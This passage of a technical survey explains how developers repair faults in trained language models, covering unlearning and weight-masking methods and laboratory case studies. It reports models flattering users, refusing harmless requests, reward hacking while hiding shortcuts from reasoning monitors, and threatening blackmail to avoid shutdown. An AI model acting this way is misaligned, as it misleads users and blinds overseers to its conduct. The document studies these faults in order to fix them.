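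The test needs to be fairly large. Hu and Tang found that 64 fresh questions were enough to remove the winner's curse on average, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points. A margin of ±2 points on a win rate near 50% takes about 2,400 prompts. Checking for rare but serious failures takes even more. If a developer finds no dangerous answers to 500 prompts, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 prompts with no failures.

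## Can a model be repaired without its preference data?

Most people who use or fine-tune a language model never see its preference data. OLMo, whose training data Ai2 has released, is an exception. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023) gives the inaccessibility of training data as one of the main reasons unlearning is harder for language models than for classifiers. Someone who finds the leggings answer in a downloaded model cannot search for the preference pairs that led to it, and usually has no copy of the reward model either. The repair then has to rely on the weights, the failing prompts and the bad answers.

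### Unlearning bad answers in the policy

XRLHF unlearns preference pairs from the reward model. Yao and colleagues instead unlearn bad answers directly from the language model. Their method needs a set of prompts with bad answers, which can come from user complaints and need not be in the training data. Each step reduces

ε₁ × L_forget + ε₂ × L_random + ε₃ × L_normal

where the three weights ε set the balance between these terms:

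- L_forget is the log-probability of the bad answers, so reducing it makes them less likely. This is called gradient ascent, because it climbs the loss that ordinary training descends.
- L_random is the usual training loss on unrelated answers to the same prompts, taken from a set of ordinary questions. It trains the model to reply with something grammatical but irrelevant.
- L_normal is KL(original model ‖ new model) on ordinary prompts, computed token by token.

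Yao and colleagues compute the KL term in the opposite direction to XRLHF because this pushes the new model to keep giving every answer the original model gave.

They compared the method with RLHF on OPT-1.3B, one of the models later used to test XRLHF. Both methods started from the pretrained model, so the experiment tested unlearning as a substitute for RLHF, not as a repair after it. The table shows the share of harmful answers to 200 unseen harmful prompts, the share of distinct tokens in those answers, and a reward model's average score for answers to ordinary questions.

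| Model | Harmful answers | Distinct tokens | Score on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 53% | 80% | −3.60 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38% | 81% | −2.92 |
| Full RLHF | 7.5% | 88% | −3.21 |
| Unlearning without random answers | 3% | 10% | −3.84 |
| Unlearning with random answers | 7% | 82% | −2.98 |

Unlearning took about 2% of the computing time of the full RLHF pipeline. This was a striking result in 2023, but the measure of success was lenient. Without the random answers, the model mostly replied to harmful prompts with spaces or repeated characters, which a classifier counts as harmless. With the random answers, it produced 14 harmful answers and the RLHF model produced 15. The two were about equally safe on this test, but only the RLHF model had also learned what to say instead.

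Yao and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but argue that when money is short, stopping harmful answers matters more than producing helpful ones. That is reasonable for a question about hurting people, but a blank reply doesn't help someone choosing clothes for an interview. In their tests, a fixed refusal worked about as well as the random answers, and it may be all a developer needs for harmful prompts.

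The loss was also a poor measure of success in the training runs. After about 200 batches, the loss on the bad answers had risen above 60, but the model still gave other harmful answers to the same prompts. These stopped only after about 1,000 batches, by which time unprotected gradient ascent had turned the answers to ordinary questions into nonsense. Because of the squeezing effect, lowering the probability of one bad answer can raise the probability of another.

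### Why gradient ascent runs away

Like the unlearning of preference pairs in XRLHF, gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, and it pushes hardest against an answer when that answer's probability is already close to zero.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, propose a loss that fades instead. They start from DPO and drop the preferred response, which leaves

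loss = (2/β) × average of ln(1 + (π/π₀)^β)

Here π and π₀ are the probabilities of the bad answer under the current and the original model. The gradient is the same as in gradient ascent, multiplied by

W = 2π^β / (π^β + π₀^β)

At the start, π equals π₀, so W is 1 and the two methods take the same step. As the bad answer becomes rarer, W approaches zero.

Consider a model with a single weight, the log-odds of recommending leggings, which starts at 0. The step size and β are both 1.

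| Steps | Log-odds with gradient ascent | Log-odds with negative preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | −99 | −5.9 |
| 1,000 | −999 | −8.3 |

At log-odds of −5.9, the model already recommends leggings less than 0.3% of the time. Further gradient ascent is useless for the target prompt, but in a real network it keeps changing weights that other answers depend on. Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove more generally that, for a simple classifier, the distance from the original weights grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under their method.

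The choice of β matters more for long answers. If each token in a 100-token answer becomes 20% less likely, the whole answer becomes about five billion times less likely. With β at 1, unlearning would have practically stopped by then. With β at 0.1, W would still be 0.19. As β approaches zero, the method becomes gradient ascent.

The main test used TOFU, a benchmark of invented biographies of 200 authors. A copy of Llama-2-7B was trained on all the biographies and then had to forget some. It passed if a statistical test could not distinguish its answers from those of a model never trained on the forgotten biographies. When 10% of the biographies had to be forgotten, only negative preference optimisation combined with ordinary training on the remaining ones passed while keeping most of the model's other abilities. Gradient ascent never passed at 5% or 10%. At 1%, its results were best at the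 sixth step and then quickly got worse.

A model that has forgotten an invented author should give fluent but wrong answers about that author, as this one did, but a fluent wrong answer to the coffee-shop question would be a failure. A developer who can write a good answer about a blazer has no reason to leave it out of training, and could pair it with the bad answer to make new preference data for ordinary DPO.

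The fading gradient also doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its other abilities. Li, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models*, rate gradient ascent as low on preserving them and preference optimisation as high. But *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) reports a case where both failed. Before unlearning, a Llama model scored 57.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing gives 25%. It scored 24.8% after gradient ascent and 27.7% after negative preference optimisation, or 28.4% when a KL penalty was added to the latter. The same study found that a higher learning rate does more damage, so preference optimisation's high rating depends partly on using a low learning rate.

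### Unlearning by reinforcement learning

Training on a model's own responses tends to cause less forgetting than training on fixed text, which suggests unlearning by reinforcement learning. Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2026), in *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, do this with a method called PURGE. To make a model forget a famous person such as Stephen King, it takes these steps:

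1. The model answers a set of questions about the person.
2. GPT-4 uses these answers to list names and concepts that describe the person, and the researchers check the list and keep the best 50.
3. The model writes a group of new answers to each question.
4. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it contains nothing on the list and 0 otherwise.
5. GRPO makes the rewarded answers more likely, with a KL penalty against large changes.

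GRPO compares answers within a group, so if they all mention something on the list, the model learns nothing from that group. PURGE therefore depends on the model sometimes avoiding the subject by chance.

The table shows results for Phi-3-Mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, averaged over separate runs for different people. All figures are percentages except the fluency score. Lower is better in the first two rows and higher in the rest.

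| Measure | Original | PURGE | Negative preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the person | 52.3 | 42.2 | 25.7 |
| Adversarial questions about the person | 60.1 | 48.1 | 36.9 |
| Questions about related facts | 53.8 | 52.5 | 45.7 |
| General ability | 68.0 | 64.4 | 68.3 |
| Truthfulness | 34.8 | 32.7 | 33.9 |
| Factual knowledge | 38.3 | 42.3 | 41.7 |
| Fluency | 133.6 | 140.9 | 133.2 |

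PURGE did little harm to knowledge of related facts, but it also removed much less of the target knowledge than negative preference optimisation did. It removed 10 points of knowledge about the person and about 1 point on related questions, compared with 27 and 8 points for negative preference optimisation. A longer PURGE run might have done as much damage. PURGE's clearest harm was the 3.6-point loss of general ability, which negative preference optimisation did not cause. The comparison isn't quite equal, since negative preference optimisation used about 22 times as much text for each person.

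Zaradoukas and colleagues also prove that the average change in any quality score between 0 and 1 is at most √(KL/2). They measured a KL divergence of about 0.05, which gives a limit of 0.16. All the observed losses were smaller, but a limit that high is a weak guarantee. The divergence also needs to be measured on the prompts whose answers should stay good, and the 0.05 appears to come from the training questions about the person.

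A list of banned words is an even cruder guide for a repair. If a developer banned "leggings" and "cropped sweater", the model could earn full reward by recommending ripped jeans or by leaving out clothes altogether. Zaradoukas and colleagues acknowledge that the reward misses paraphrases and that the model may still contain knowledge it no longer outputs.

Later methods refine the reward. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) uses an AI judge to check whether an answer reveals the forbidden knowledge and whether it is readable, and adds examples that the model should still handle normally. RULE, which *Replay What Matters* (2026) develops further, first trains the model to refuse the target questions, then uses reinforcement learning to help it distinguish them more precisely from other questions. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) criticises most methods of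 this kind for giving every token in an answer the same reward, which suppresses harmless words along with the revealing ones. ReMax has the same weakness.

A judge that can check readability could also check whether the recommended clothes suit the occasion. The reward would then favour answers that recommend the blazer, instead of only penalising those that recommend leggings, and the developer would be doing an ordinary RLHF repair with someone else's judge. A public reward model could serve the same purpose. Combining it with XRLHF's penalty on protected prompts would allow a repair without any preference data, but nobody has shown how well this works compared with the full method.

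### Damage close to the removed topic

A model can keep its general scores after unlearning and still fail on harmless questions near the removed topic. Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RA²* on models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge, including biology. One of the methods, RMU, retrains the model so that text about the hazardous topic produces meaningless internal activations. The resulting model scored 56.4% on MMLU, but 29.4% on the same questions when a hazardous question preceded each one. It correctly named chlorophyll when asked which pigment makes plants green, but produced gibberish when a preface to the question mentioned biosecurity.

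The hazardous question might confuse any model, but that can explain only part of the fall in score. Ling and colleagues propose a method that moves the activations towards those of nearby ordinary text instead of towards noise. Their model scored 56.6% without the hazardous question and 43.0% with it, a loss of about 14 points instead of 27.

One would expect this pattern from the kernel. In the coffee-shop repair, a developer should test questions that mention an interview but ask about something else, such as how to get there or what to eat beforehand.

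### Changing only a few weights

Another way to limit side effects is to leave most of the weights unchanged. *RESCUE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looks for a small part of the network that produces a model's errors and trains only that part. The idea resembles the earlier two-weight example, where the best repair changed only the weight that the weekend question did not use.

The method works on the rows of the weight matrices in the network's feed-forward layers. Each row computes one number from its input, and Llama-3.1-8B has about a million such rows. RESCUE starts with questions that the model gets wrong and others that it gets right. Another language model edits each wrong answer as little as possible to make it correct. The repair then has four steps:

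1. **Mask search.** All the weights stay fixed, and each row gets a switch. Training adjusts the switches so that the corrected answers become more likely and the answers that were already right stay likely. A limit on each matrix keeps the number of switched-off rows small.
2. **Refinement by reinforcement learning.** With the selected rows off, the model writes several new answers to each failed question. A score for the final answer and the reasoning shows which attempts were better than the group's average, and an update in the style of GRPO adjusts the switches. This step is needed because the edited answers are not what the model would write by itself, so a search based only on them can miss rows that cause errors in free writing.
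3. **Pruning.** RESCUE turns rows back on in groups, starting with those it was least sure about. If accuracy holds on both the failed and the correct questions, the group stays on.
4. **Restricted tuning.** The remaining rows are the suspected source of the errors. RESCUE turns them on again and trains only them on the corrected answers, giving extra weight to the final result.

The second step also protects good answers by removing the part of an update that conflicts with them, much like the corrected update g′ described earlier. If a change breaks the limits on accuracy, RESCUE returns to the last acceptable set of switches.

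Llama-3.1-8B originally got 6.0% right on a mixed set of failures from GSM8K. Turning off 1.40% of the rows raised this to 69.0%, and restricted tuning raised it to 75.5%. The corresponding figures for Qwen3-8B were 0%, 50.5% and 53.5%.

These figures look more impressive than they are, because three-quarters of the repair set was training data. A model that memorised all of that and solved almost none of the remaining questions would also score about 75%. Accuracy on the general GSM8K test is better evidence:

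| Model | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning with small adapters | RESCUE without steps 2 and 3 | RESCUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 80% | 88% | 87% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 50% | 73% | 77% |

RESCUE beat ordinary fine-tuning by only 3 points on Qwen, and it beat a simpler version of itself by 4 points on both Qwen and Llama. Its 27-point lead over fine-tuning on Llama is weak evidence of RESCUE's effectiveness, because fine-tuning lowered accuracy there from 73% to 50% and was probably badly tuned.

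Even the small margins may be due to chance. All these scores are whole percentages, and the averages over eight other benchmarks are close to multiples of one-eighth of a point. This pattern would appear if each benchmark had only 100 questions, in which case a 3-point margin would be a difference of three questions. But rounding the scores before averaging would produce the same pattern, so the benchmarks may have more questions than that.

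Liu, Yu and colleagues report that the repaired models kept an average of 99.4% of their performance on the eight non-target benchmarks. This average seems to include repairs of single, narrow error patterns. For the four mixed repairs, two in mathematics and two in medicine, the average works out to about 98.5%. The worst case was Llama's medical repair, which lowered the benchmark average from 62.4% to 59.75%. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered it more, to 58.9%.

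The experiments on narrow patterns give good evidence that the method finds something real. Each pattern was a set of problems with the same structure but different names and numbers. Turning off less than 1% of the rows raised accuracy from 0–36% to 76–95%. For four of the patterns, the researchers also ran the same optimisation on ten random sets of rows of the same size, and none got above 30%.

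But the effect of turning off the rows depended heavily on wording. When the researchers rephrased the problems and turned off the same rows, Qwen's accuracy rose by an average of 15 points, compared with 87 points on the original wording. On one pattern, it rose only from 17% to 25%. Llama's average gain was 46 points. Accuracy improved in all ten cases, so the rows are not tied only to particular phrases, but a repair of the coffee-shop question would be of little use if it often failed on "café".

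The repairs could be combined. After five successive repairs of different patterns, no earlier repair had lost more than 8 points. This matters because users report failures one at a time.

RESCUE repairs reasoning errors, where a program can compare the final answer with the correct one. A preference failure has no correct answer to compare against, so a developer could replace the check with a reward model and use an edited answer about a blazer. However, it is unknown whether a small set of rows produces the leggings answer, and the advice about casual clothes may well depend on the same rows.

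### Needless refusals

Like the pair about casual pants, correct examples of refusals can cause failures on other prompts. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may also refuse to explain how to kill a Python process, even though that only means stopping a program.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* traces this to the similarity kernel. During safety training, the kernel between harmful prompts and prompts that only sound harmful was high and hardly changed, so refusals spread from the harmful prompts to the harmless ones. Even the probability of refusing a normal question about hurricanes rose to around 10% partway through training, then fell.

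The proposed remedy is a short training stage before safety training. It uses 500 harmful prompts and 250 harmless prompts that sound harmful, all without answers. A contrastive loss pulls together the activations of prompts in the same group and pushes the two groups apart, with the strongest effect on the pairs that are hardest to separate. The loss acts on a middle layer while the later layers stay frozen. The study proves that separating the activations also lowers an upper limit on the kernel, assuming, among other things, that the model behaves almost linearly near its current weights. In the safety training that follows, the model learns to refuse from 1,000 harmful prompts mixed with 20,000 ordinary instructions.

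The table compares this with safety training alone and with two repairs applied afterwards. Surgical edits the model's activations to remove a direction linked to needless refusals, and SCANS uses a classifier to decide how to adjust the activations for each prompt. Each cell gives the percentages for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, in that order.

| Method | Harmless prompts answered (OR-Bench) | Harmful prompts handled safely | Quality win rate |
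|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training alone | 34 / 59 | 95 / 93 | 50 / 50 |
| Contrastive stage first | 71 / 85 | 94 / 91 | 45.8 / 46.0 |
| Surgical | 71 / 53 | 93 / 91 | 35.7 / 46.2 |
| SCANS | 50 / 86 | 94 / 88 | 45.5 / 45.5 |

The contrastive stage greatly reduced needless refusals but lowered safety by one or two points. It did more harm to the quality of ordinary answers. GPT-4o-mini rated the model with safety training alone as better in about 54% of comparisons. Llama's scores on two tests of science knowledge also fell by 5 or 6 points. On the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, safety and quality both improved.

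In another comparison, adding the 250 harmless prompts to the safety training data instead raised the share of OR-Bench prompts that Qwen2.5-7B answered from 34% to 53%, with no measurable loss of safety or quality. Llama's share stayed at 59%. This method doesn't always work, but it is the safer choice for a developer who cares most about side effects.

The contrastive stage prevents a failure instead of repairing one, because it requires a model that has not yet had safety training. The experiments used supervised examples of refusals, not RLHF. Someone with only the finished model has to use a method like Surgical or SCANS, whose results varied much more between models. Surgical increased needless refusals on Llama.

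The idea could still help with a targeted repair. Before training on the interview question, a developer could separate prompts about formal occasions from prompts about casual ones, which might stop the model from recommending a blazer for the weekend too. The "café" and "coffee shop" versions of the interview question would have to stay in the same group, or repairing one would not repair the other.

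### Choosing the examples for a repair

All these methods need examples of the failure, and the choice of examples can matter as much as the method. *An Empirical Study of Sample Selection Strategies for Large Language Model Repair* (Li and Wang, 2025) compares ways of selecting half of a dataset used to make models less toxic. It covers four models with 0.8 to 2.8 billion parameters, mostly from the GPT-2 generation.

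Their own method groups the examples by meaning and takes those farthest from the centre of each group. They call these boundary examples, meaning that they lie at the edge of a cluster of similar texts, not on the line between good and bad answers. In the coffee-shop case, they would be unusual versions of the interview question. This method often gave the best balance between lower toxicity and good prediction of ordinary text. Random selection also did well on larger models.

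The choice of prompts mattered more for continued training than for DPO. Across selections, GPT-2 XL's toxicity ranged from 10.8% to 27.7% after continued training on good text, but only from 36% to 41% after DPO. Li and Wang suggest that DPO is less sensitive to the choice of prompts because it learns mainly from the contrast between two answers. But the worst selection for continued training produced less toxicity than the best one for DPO, so DPO's lower sensitivity is not much of an advantage here.

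The rankings of the selection methods are less certain. The toxicity test used only 50 prompts. In one setting, training on a random half of the data reduced toxicity more than twice as much as training on the full dataset. The random half contains nothing that the full set lacks, so either the longer training did harm or the measurements are very noisy. The overall score also adds a toxicity percentage to two measures of text prediction, so the ranking depends on the units.

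Selection methods that rank examples by gradients or difficulty take more computation and brought little benefit in these tests. A developer with a few hundred examples of a failure could therefore start with a random sample and add some unusual versions of the prompt.

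## What happened when laboratories repaired their own models?

Unlike an outside developer, a company that trains its own models can search the training data, inspect the reward models, go back to an earlier version or train again. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have described four faults that arose in their models' training, including blackmail in fictional tests and a habit of mentioning goblins.

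### The goblin habit

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a fault that was harmless in any single answer. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors more and more often. In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins asked OpenAI to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1's launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. This did not seem alarming until GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase.

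The second investigation found that most mentions of "goblin" came from ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which used a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) to ask for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses. The remaining third of the mentions appeared in responses to users who had not chosen that personality.

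To find the cause, researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare training responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score responses with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. But those responses may also have been more playful in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the words themselves raised the scores. An easy test would be to replace "goblin" with a plainer noun and score the response again.

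OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Even so, as creature words became more common with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. If the rate triples from 1 in 1,000 responses to 3 in 1,000 with the prompt, and from 1 in 50,000 to 3 in 50,000 without it, the log-probability rises by ln 3, or about 1.1, in both cases. Ren and Sutherland's formula uses this change in log-probability. By that measure, the system prompt did almost nothing to keep the change local, although mentions of goblins remained much rarer without it.

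OpenAI then reinforced the habit by training models partly on responses written by other models, since a tic rewarded in one stage can enter the training examples for a later one. A search of GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, but most mentions of frogs were relevant.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures, and filtered examples containing creature words from its training data. Retiring the personality did not change GPT-5.4 Thinking's weights, but it reduced the mentions because users could no longer select the prompt that brought out most of them. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with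 it.

For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI therefore added an instruction to the developer prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes it. It forbids the model from mentioning six named creatures or any other animal unless they are clearly relevant to the user's request. Such an instruction takes effect at once and is easy to undo, and OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without it. The instruction can't harm or improve answers in other products.

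OpenAI has fairly good evidence for its diagnosis but little evidence that its fixes worked. It gives no figures for how well the instruction worked, or for a model trained without the reward and the creature examples. Removing the reward and the examples together would also leave it unclear which change mattered. The OLMo 2 experiments compared deleting suspect data with deleting random data, and OpenAI could do the same. It could also check whether filtering by word removed useful examples, such as explanations of folklore or answers about real pigeons.

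### Restoring the old GPT-4o

A year earlier, OpenAI had dealt with a more serious fault by abandoning the model. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that reached all ChatGPT users on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

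Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest answer 0.3 points above a flattering one, and two changes each shift the scores by 0.2 in the flattering answer's favor. Together they put the honest answer 0.1 behind, but testing them one at a time would not reveal this, because the honest answer still leads by 0.1 with either change alone.

OpenAI tested the combined model, and the automated evaluations generally looked good. A small group of users tried it and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model. The user trial was a poor safeguard against sycophancy because it measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, much the same signal that was used in training.

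By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, then began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday. The full rollback took about 24 hours.

Unlike a repair, a rollback doesn't require anyone to know what caused the bad answers. Its side effects are also fairly predictable, because people have already used the earlier model. But a rollback also removes the update's improvements. If an update improves the answers to 150 of 1,000 prompts and worsens the answers to 100 others, a rollback recovers the 100 and loses the 150. A successful repair would recover the 100 and keep the 150, but it would take longer and might fail. When the bad answers encourage people to act on their anger, a rollback is the better first step.

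A rollback also requires an acceptable earlier version. The goblins had accumulated over several model generations, so rolling back far enough to remove them would have meant giving up months of other improvements. The coffee-shop answer is even harder to fix this way, because the fault came from the original RLHF training and the only earlier version is the SFT model. The restored GPT-4o was still somewhat sycophantic, and OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while before the update.

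Restoring the old weights did not test the explanation either, because it reversed all the changes at once and would have worked whichever of them was responsible. To separate the effects of three changes, OpenAI would have to train a model with each of the eight combinations and measure sycophancy in all of them. It published no such experiment, so the role of the thumbs-up signal remains a plausible inference.

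### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Users could see both OpenAI faults. But training can make a fault harder to see by penalising the evidence of it, which happened by accident at Google.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this text for signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task properly. For example, a model might write a program that returns the values a test expects instead of calculating them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

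*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that gives figures for a small training run, which did not produce any released model. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

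The table combines these percentages for a model that starts with 100 shortcuts. This assumes the 26% increase applies to shortcuts as a whole, although Google may have measured the two figures differently.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |

On this estimate, unmentioned shortcuts quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. The 61% drop is much larger, probably because it counts words, and the model used fewer of them even when it mentioned a shortcut. A developer who tracked only the words would have reported a large improvement in a model that was cheating more.

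Google also had a comparable run in which the penalty was no longer based on the model's reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about hacking, though it comes from a single comparison. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the increase in shortcuts, which might have happened anyway as the model learned which ones worked.

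Google's general policy is to avoid training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. Instead, it uses the monitors' findings to harden its training environments, according to a passage the blogger thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. For example, if a programming task accepts a fake solution, developers can fix the task so that the shortcut earns no reward. They can then still use the model's reasoning to check whether the fix worked.

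The goblin repair carries a milder version of the same risk. If a model switched from goblins to wizards, a count of creature words would fall even if its answers were just as whimsical. So a developer needs a second measure of the fault, one not used in the repair, such as people's ratings of whether the metaphors suit the question.

### Teaching Claude to explain its choices

Anthropic compared several ways to repair its Claude models' willingness to use blackmail. In one of its tests, an AI agent with access to a company's email learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes threatened to expose the affair. The people and the company were invented, but the fault was serious because such a model might one day handle real email.

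Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three possible causes. The safety training might have rewarded such behaviour by mistake, other training might have encouraged it, or the safety training might not have covered this kind of situation. They concluded that the gap in coverage was largely responsible. Nearly all the safety data was ordinary chat without tools, so the model had seen few examples of how to behave as an agent.

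Part of their evidence is that further reinforcement learning reduced the misbehaviour, even in a model that had received none of the new repair data. But this training used only tasks aimed at preventing harm, so the result is evidence against a fault in those tasks and little evidence about training on programming or other skills. If the misbehaviour came from a gap in the training, the repair had to add something new.

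The obvious repair was to train on similar cases. Kutasov and colleagues generated thousands of dilemmas in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means, and kept the responses in which it refused to use them. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of these responses, then measured how often it misbehaved in three tests involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

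| Added training data | Size in tokens | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI declines | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI declines and discusses its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The researchers produced the third row by adding an instruction to the system prompt while the model wrote its responses, then removing it before training. The instruction told the model to be open, respect rules even when it objected to them, and leave final decisions to people. This form of self-distillation worked far better than training on responses that were correct but contained less ethical reasoning.

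The last row is more surprising. In this data, the user has the dilemma and the model only gives advice, with no tools and no threat to itself. This data matched the largest set of similar dilemmas with one twenty-eighth as much text.

The change of subject was not enough by itself. Claude wrote a first response to each request for advice, then reviewed it against the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, and rewrote it. Without this rewriting step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, barely better than with no added data. Leaving out a similar step for the prompts raised the rate only to 2%. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the benefit to the explanations of why an action is right. That fits the results, but rewriting may also have improved the responses in other ways, such as catching bad advice.

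The researchers then automatically audited the models for many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misalignment in this audit. The model trained on advice had the best overall score, ahead of the models trained on the small and large sets of dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, was trained on the artificial dilemmas and almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the dilemmas. The two models differ in many other ways, so the experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence.

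Training on the dilemmas improved the target cases and left other behaviour alone, as a targeted repair should, but those cases were only a sample of a broader fault. Training on them also made the test less useful, because a low score no longer meant that the model behaved well elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training sensible for narrow problems, such as a single known trick for getting round a model's safeguards. The leggings answer may be a narrow problem of this kind, or it may be one sign that the model gives too little weight to the occasion. Testing the model on questions about weddings, funerals and court appearances would help to show which.

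In another set of experiments, the researchers trained a pretrained model on artificial documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, before teaching it to hold conversations. The stories were not about blackmail, but the model's blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% for a model that skipped this step. The starting point and the test differed from those in the table, so the 19% doesn't mean that documents work less well than advice. In a smaller Claude model, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

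### Missing controls and side effects

Of the four accounts, only Anthropic's compares several repairs, and most of its measurements concern alignment. A model that has learned to discuss ethics at length might also lecture users who only want help with a spreadsheet, or refuse harmless requests more often. Detecting either problem would require separate tests of ordinary answers. Kutasov and colleagues add that their methods may work differently on another company's models.

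Neither OpenAI case has published win rates on unrelated prompts from before and after the repair, or counts of good answers that turned bad. The company may well have measured both internally. Retraining a large model just to serve as a control is expensive, and a company facing public complaints has good reason to fix the fault first. But the published accounts can't show how often such repairs damage other answers, and companies may be less inclined to describe repairs that caused damage.

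Better measurements during training could make up for some of the missing controls. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, notes that current discussion of why a trait becomes more common in reinforcement learning is mostly qualitative. It proposes a mathematical framework, trait selection decomposition, for measuring the training pressures responsible. In a case like the goblins, such measurements might show how much of the increase came from the Nerdy reward and how much from other rewards in the same run. OpenAI would still need to test the effect of the reused fine-tuning data separately, by training one copy of the model with the creature examples and one without.
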